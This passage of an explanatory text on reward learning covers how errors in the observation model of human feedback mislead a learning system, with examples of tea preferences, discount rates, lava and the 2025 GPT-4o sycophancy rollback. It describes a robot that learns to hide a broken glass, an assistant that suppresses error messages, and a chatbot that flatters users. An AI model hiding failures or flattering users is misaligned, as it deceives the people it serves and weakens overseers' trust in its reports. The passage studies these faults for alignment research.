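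Like the two engineers' robots with fixed weights, these two behave identically if Rosa can't answer questions, but they need different repairs. The first robot's coffee candidate is on the wrong scale, and dividing that candidate's scores by ten fixes the error. The second robot may have good scores but a mistaken belief that Rosa probably wants coffee, perhaps because her sister left a coffee cup in the sink. Dividing its coffee scores by ten would make it serve tea, but it would still draw the wrong conclusion from the next cup it found.

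## Errors that appear when the learning rule is written out

Two robots can make coffee for an absent Rosa for different reasons, so an engineer who wants to repair one has to write out its learning rule. This means listing the candidate utility functions, their starting probabilities (the *prior*), the observation model, and the data the robot will receive. The engineer then supposes that one item is wrong and calculates the utility the robot expects and the utility Rosa gets.

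### Polite answers

On the tea-and-coffee morning, the robot gives tea a probability of 0.6 and assumes that Rosa tells the truth. It expects 0.9 from asking her and serving what she names. Now suppose that on half the mornings when she wants coffee, she politely says "tea". Three things can happen. She wants tea and says so (probability 0.6), she wants coffee and says so (0.2), or she wants coffee, says "tea" and gets tea (0.2). The true value of asking is therefore

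$$0.6\times0.9+0.2\times0.9+0.2\times(-0.1)=0.7.$$

If she gives the polite answer on a share q of the mornings when she wants coffee, asking is worth 0.9 − 0.4q. Serving tea without asking is worth 0.6, so the two are equal when q is 0.75. If she gives the polite answer on more than 75% of those mornings, the robot would do better not to ask. It asks anyway, because its estimate for asking is still 0.9.

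Below 75%, the mistake doesn't affect what the robot does. A robot that knew about the politeness would give tea a probability of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 after hearing "tea", and would still serve it. The mistake also isn't obvious in the mixture utility W, which gives 0.9 to asking, hearing "tea" and serving tea. That value looks plausible, but the correct figure is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × (−0.1) = 0.65.

The robot's forecasts are more revealing. It expects to hear "tea" on 60% of mornings and hears it on 80%. But an engineer who noticed this might raise the prior for tea to 0.8 and keep assuming that Rosa is truthful. The new model would correctly predict how often she says "tea" and still be wrong about what she wants. To distinguish politeness from a taste for tea, the engineer needs other evidence, such as how often she leaves her cup half full.

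Every kind of feedback needs an observation model. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a general form for one. The engineer states which options the person had, which robot behaviour each option stands for, and how reliably the person picks the better one. If Rosa switches the robot off, for example, her options were pressing the switch, which stands for the robot staying where it is, and doing nothing, which stands for the robot carrying on. The robot can infer that she probably preferred it to stay where it is.

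Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people praised or punished a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations. A robot that treats "well done" as a fixed number of points will overestimate how well it did when the praise comes from someone who expected very little.

Engineers can also be wrong about which options a person had when nobody lists them explicitly. Suppose the robot sees Rosa take tea from the cupboard and assumes that she could have taken coffee. With the Boltzmann model and β = 2, its probability that she wants tea rises from 0.6 to 0.92. If the coffee jar was empty, her choice was no evidence of what she wanted, and the probability should have stayed at 0.6. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work by Freedman and colleagues showing that mistakes of this kind can be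 catastrophic.

### Values that behaviour cannot settle

Watching Rosa for longer would not be enough for a robot to learn the observation model too. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't determine both her values and the way she acts on them. They use the word *planner* for whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including that person's biases.

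Suppose Rosa drinks tea every morning and the robot can already predict everything she does. At least three explanations fit her behaviour exactly:

- She likes tea and chooses what she likes.
- She hates tea and chooses what she hates.
- She has no preferences and drinks tea regardless.

A robot that accepted the first explanation would make Rosa tea, and one that accepted the second would make her anything but tea. In the general version of the first explanation, the reward function gives 1 to whatever the person does, as the 0/1 function did for the loose wire. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Watching Rosa in more situations doesn't rule out any reward function, because some planner would fit the new behaviour too.

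Scientists usually handle this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function together. Running the planner on the reward function reproduces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. The three explanations above add only a few lines to that description, so they are close to the minimum length. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function also adds very little, so simplicity can't distinguish a sensible account of Rosa from one in which she wants the opposite and always fails to get it.

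They also conjecture that the sensible account is more complicated than the three silly ones, because it would have to specify every human bias in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. This makes the conjecture plausible. The result also depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, since somebody could invent one in which the sensible account is a single symbol.

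Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people regularly work out what others want, and often agree about it. They conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and can't have got these from observation alone. Engineers would have to give the robot similar assumptions. Asking Rosa what she wants doesn't avoid the difficulty, because her answer is also behaviour, and the robot has to assume something about whether she means it.

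In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data with the help of a few assumptions. They simulated people moving around small mazes where some squares gave rewards and others penalties. Some of the simulated people were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. The researchers assumed that each person planned in the same way in every maze, and also either that the person was close to rational or that the rewards in some of the mazes were known.

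The researchers used a neural network to model the person's planner and infer the rewards. The table shows how much of the available reward an ideal planner would collect using the inferred rewards, averaged over twelve kinds of simulated person.

| How the researchers modelled the person | Share of the available reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Assumed rational with random mistakes | 79.7% |
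| Learned from mazes with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned from behaviour alone, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% |
| Learned from behaviour alone, without that start | 2.6% |

We would expect the result in the last row from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Yet the network in that row predicted behaviour very well. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, it predicted 72.4% of moves in new mazes, compared with 63.6% for the network that started from a rational planner. An engineer choosing between the two by predictive accuracy would have picked the one that had learned almost nothing about the rewards.

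Learning the planner also had a drawback, because the network was only an approximate planner. When the person was perfectly rational, the network trained on known rewards led to 86.9% of the available reward, while an exact planning program led to 98.1%. But the exact program led to only 8.7% when the person made random mistakes. Shah and colleagues recommend combining what psychologists know about biases with what a network can learn.

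In simulations, Chan, Critch and Dragan (*Human irrationality*, 2021) found that a robot with a correct model of a person's bias often learned more about her preferences than it could have from a perfectly rational person. In one of their examples, a far-sighted driver merges and stays in her lane whether or not she likes to drive fast. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if she likes speed and stays in her lane if she doesn't, so the robot can infer her preference from her driving.

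When the robot treated a biased person as rational apart from random mistakes, however, the results were sometimes worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its prior. Likewise, a robot that takes a very polite Rosa at her word can do worse than one that ignores what she says. Chan and colleagues also found that knowing the type of bias, without its exact strength, could be enough to get better results than assuming random mistakes. An engineer who knows that Rosa is often polite should therefore include politeness in the model, even if the engineer has to guess how often she is polite.

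### How wrong the observation model can be

Every model of people is wrong somewhere, so designers need to know how much damage a small error can do. Skalse and Abate study this for *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from behaviour. According to *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, the answer matters because behaviour does not need labelling, so far more of it is available to learn from than human ratings. If small errors in the model led to large errors in the reward function, researchers should probably give up on the method.

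Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if the functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. For the Boltzmann model, Skalse and Abate work out exactly which errors are tolerable. The learned reward function is sure to be close to the true one only if the person behaves as the model predicts for a slightly different reward function. For example, Rosa might choose like a Boltzmann chooser who likes tea a little more than Rosa does. There is no reason to expect most human biases to take this form.

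They then consider small errors of any kind in the observed behaviour, and prove that no continuous model, including the Boltzmann model, gives a useful guarantee. A model is continuous if small changes in the reward function lead to small changes in predicted behaviour. Suppose Rosa prefers tea to coffee by only 0.01. With β = 2 she chooses tea 50.5% of the time, and if she preferred coffee by 0.01 she would choose tea 49.5% of the time. An error of one percentage point in the robot's records is enough to reverse the preference it infers.

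Rosa would hardly mind the reversal in this case, because she barely cares which drink she gets. The measure depends only on the order of the policies, so it treats the reversal as the worst possible error. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their measure is strict and that weaker guarantees may hold under another one.

An error in the assumed discount rate can do more harm. Suppose Rosa values a reward tomorrow at 0.99 times the same reward today. She is then indifferent to a loan that is worth 990 to her today and takes away 1,000 tomorrow. The robot assumes a rate of 0.98, so it infers from her indifference that repaying the loan would take away 990/0.98, or about 1,010.

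Engineers later correct the rate in the robot's planning program but keep the rewards it has learned. It now values the loan at

$$990-0.99\times1{,}010\approx-10,$$

so it would sacrifice ten cups of the right drink to keep her out of a loan she doesn't mind. If the loan were ten times larger, the error would be too. A closer guess at the rate therefore gives no guarantee, because a large enough loan makes up for it. Skalse and Abate prove that this holds for any difference in the discount rate, and that any error about how actions lead to outcomes has a similar effect.

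A wrong value of β, on the other hand, is harmless by their measure, because it changes only the scale of Rosa's inferred rewards.

These theorems describe the worst case. In Shah and colleagues' mazes, assuming random mistakes was wrong for most of the simulated people but still led to about 80% of the available reward. Designers may be able to rule out in advance the reward functions that cause the trouble, as long as they don't rule out the true one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which collects these and earlier results, argues that it will never be realistic to expect a model free of all such errors. A sensible precaution is to repeat the learning with several plausible discount rates and check whether the robot's important decisions change.

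### What the evaluator cannot see

So far the robot has misread a person who knew what had happened. In RLHF, the person who judges an answer may not know. A chatbot that searches the web or runs software does much of its work out of the user's sight. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF learns from such a person. If G(h) is the true value of a history and o(h) is the part of it that she sees, RLHF learns

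$$G_{\text{obs}}(h)=\sum_{h'}B(h'\mid o(h))\,G(h'),$$

where B gives her probabilities for what happened, based on what she saw. In other words, it learns how good each history looks.

Suppose the robot washes one of Rosa's glasses. With probability 0.6 it puts a clean glass on the table, which is worth 1. Otherwise the glass breaks. This is worth −1 if the robot shows her the pieces and −1.5 if it hides them, because she may step on one. If she sees neither a clean glass nor any pieces, she thinks it equally likely that the robot hid the pieces and that it never touched the glass, which would be worth 0. She therefore values the empty table at −0.75.

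| What the robot does | True value | How it looks to Rosa |
|---|---|---|
| Washes the glass and shows any pieces | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Washes the glass and hides any pieces | 0 | 0.3 |
| Leaves the glass alone | 0 | −0.75 |

A robot trained on a person's judgements hides the pieces of a broken glass. She would rate not hiding them more highly only if she thought a hidden breakage was more than twice as likely as an untouched glass.

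Lang and colleagues use a similar example in which an assistant installs software and can suppress the error messages. They call the fault *deceptive inflation*, where the policy looks better than the alternative partly because it makes the person overestimate the results. In the opposite fault, *overjustification*, the assistant gives up real value to avoid being underrated. For example, if the user is too suspicious of a silent installation, the assistant learns to print a long log that the user would rather not read.

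Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these two faults must appear under certain conditions. Suppose what the person sees is fully determined by what happened. Then a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of the faults compared with any truly best policy that doesn't look best. The same holds for DPO, which learns from the same judgements. The theorem is about ideal training, but they also cite experiments from 2024 in which language models learned deceptive behaviour from evaluators who had an incomplete view or too little time.

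An engineer could try to correct for what Rosa can't see by including her beliefs in the observation model. This led to the best policy in three of four small test cases, while ordinary RLHF never did. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback in that case didn't fully determine the values.

The broken glass shows how this can happen. From Rosa's feedback and her beliefs, the robot can work out that hidden pieces and an untouched glass are worth −0.75 on average. That fits −1.5 for hidden pieces and 0 for an untouched glass, but it also fits the reverse. Under the reversed values, hiding the pieces is the best policy. More feedback of the same kind can't show which values are right, so Rosa has to look in the bin at least sometimes.

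Lang and colleagues prove that when no such ambiguity remains, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the learned values. This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate, who consider other kinds of error and measure them by the ranking of policies.

### When the right goal is not on the list

Bayes's rule only compares the candidates with each other, so it can make a robot very confident in one of them even if all of them are wrong. Suppose Rosa wants cocoa, but the robot offers only tea or coffee. She doesn't care which she gets, so she picks at random. The robot uses the Boltzmann model with β = 2, under which each "tea" multiplies the odds of tea by about 7.4 and each "coffee" divides them by the same number. Over ten mornings she says "tea" six times and "coffee" four times. The odds of tea rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × 7.4², or about 82, so the robot is 99% sure that she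 wants tea.

The robot's own probabilities don't reveal this error, but the engineer can catch it by checking how well the winning candidate predicts the answers. If Rosa wanted tea and the model were right, she would say "coffee" in at least four of ten answers only about 2% of the time.

Designers can also leave things out when they write a reward function by hand. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the written function as evidence of what its designers want, much like an answer from Rosa. The paper's observation model assumes that designers tend to write functions that produce good behaviour in the settings they had in mind.

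In the paper's example, a designer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps of dirt and grass and doesn't consider that it might meet lava. A robot that takes her reward function literally may drive through lava. The proposed robot infers that her function gives no information about lava, because any score for lava would have produced the same behaviour on her test maps.

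A robot that maximised expected reward would still treat lava as harmless if it thought scores of −10, 0 and 10 equally likely, because they average 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made the robot choose the route with the best worst case. In their simulations this kept it off the lava much more reliably, though less so when it relied on a program that sorted terrain into the three familiar types. Such a robot no longer maximises a mixture utility. It would also avoid a giant pot of gold if its designers had never mentioned one, so the researchers expect asking the designers follow-up questions to matter more than caution.

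The method still needs a pool of candidate reward functions that includes one close to the true reward function. For instance, if the robot could score terrain only by adding up amounts of red, green and blue, probably no candidate would describe what Alice wants.

### When two sources disagree

Disagreement between sources can reveal a mistake that neither would reveal alone. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, imagine another Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. Perhaps she mentions toast to impress her friends, or perhaps she wants to eat healthily and gives in to temptation. Either way, at least one of the robot's observation models, which relate her words and her choices to her preferences, must be wrong.

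The usual Bayesian calculation hides the conflict. Suppose toast and cake start with equal probabilities, Alice's words favour toast by 99 to 1, and her past choices favour cake by 999 to 1. Combining these odds gives about 10 to 1 for cake, so the robot is 91% sure of cake. But its models of her words and her choices have contradicted each other, so it should trust both less.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose a method that keeps a range of possible reward functions. A program simulates one agent that pursues what Alice says she wants and another that pursues what she usually chooses. It mixes their behaviour in various proportions and finds a reward function that would explain each mixture. They prove that following any of these functions is at least as good for Alice as following the worse of the two sources.

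How much doubt to keep is a matter of judgement. In the researchers' test kitchen, a robot can make flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast. One source gives cake 3 points, the other gives toast 3, and both give pasta 1. With the main method, the robot makes dough, which can still become either cake or toast. But if each source is wrong about the food it scores highest, pasta is the best choice, and the robot can't make it because it has used up the flour. With a more cautious version of the method, the robot keeps the flour and makes nothing until it learns more. The researchers tested both versions only in this toy kitchen.

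### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it because it flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see the problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

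The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so a thumbs-up is weaker evidence that an answer is good. Taking the ratings at face value repeats the mistake of taking Rosa's "tea" literally.

OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal was one of several changes that had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Suppose, for example, that frank answers score 0.25 more than flattering ones, and each of three changes raises the score of flattering answers by 0.1. Frank answers still score higher with any one or two of the changes, but with all three, flattering answers lead by 0.05.

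The checks before release had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users and judged the trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users reward flattery, a flattering model does well in such a trial. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery, and it released the update because users seemed to like the model. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to give testers' judgements more weight.

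OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, adds that the company had relied too much on short-term feedback and would now give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That is a better observation model, because users may tire of flattery, but it still assumes that satisfied users are well served.

### The same faults in both descriptions

An engineer can look for each of these faults in the learning rule or in the single objective that results from it. A bad result is often easier to see in the objective, as long as someone thinks to score the right history.

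| Fault | In the learning rule | In the single objective | Easier to see in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa politely says "tea" | Every answer counts as true | Serving tea after "tea" scores 0.9 instead of 0.65 | The learning rule, because 0.9 looks normal |
| Rosa drinks tea without caring about it | Her choices count as proof of what she likes | Tea scores highly | The learning rule, because the score doesn't show the assumption |
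| The discount rate is slightly wrong | 0.98 instead of 0.99 | A loan she doesn't mind scores −10 | The objective, because 0.98 looks close enough |
| Rosa can't see the broken glass | Her view counts as the whole truth | Hiding the pieces scores −0.75 and showing them −1 | The objective, because the robot plainly gains by hiding them |
| Rosa wants cocoa | No candidate values cocoa | Cocoa never scores above 0 | The learning rule, because the list has only two candidates |
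| Nobody thought of lava | The tests are no evidence about lava | Crossing lava carries no penalty | The learning rule, because it shows what the tests left out |
| Alice asks for toast and eats cake | The two sources contradict each other | Cake scores 0.91 and toast 0.09 | The learning rule, because the scores hide the conflict |
| Users approve of flattery | A thumbs-up counts as proof of a good answer | A flattering answer can outscore a frank one | The objective, if somebody scores a flattering answer |
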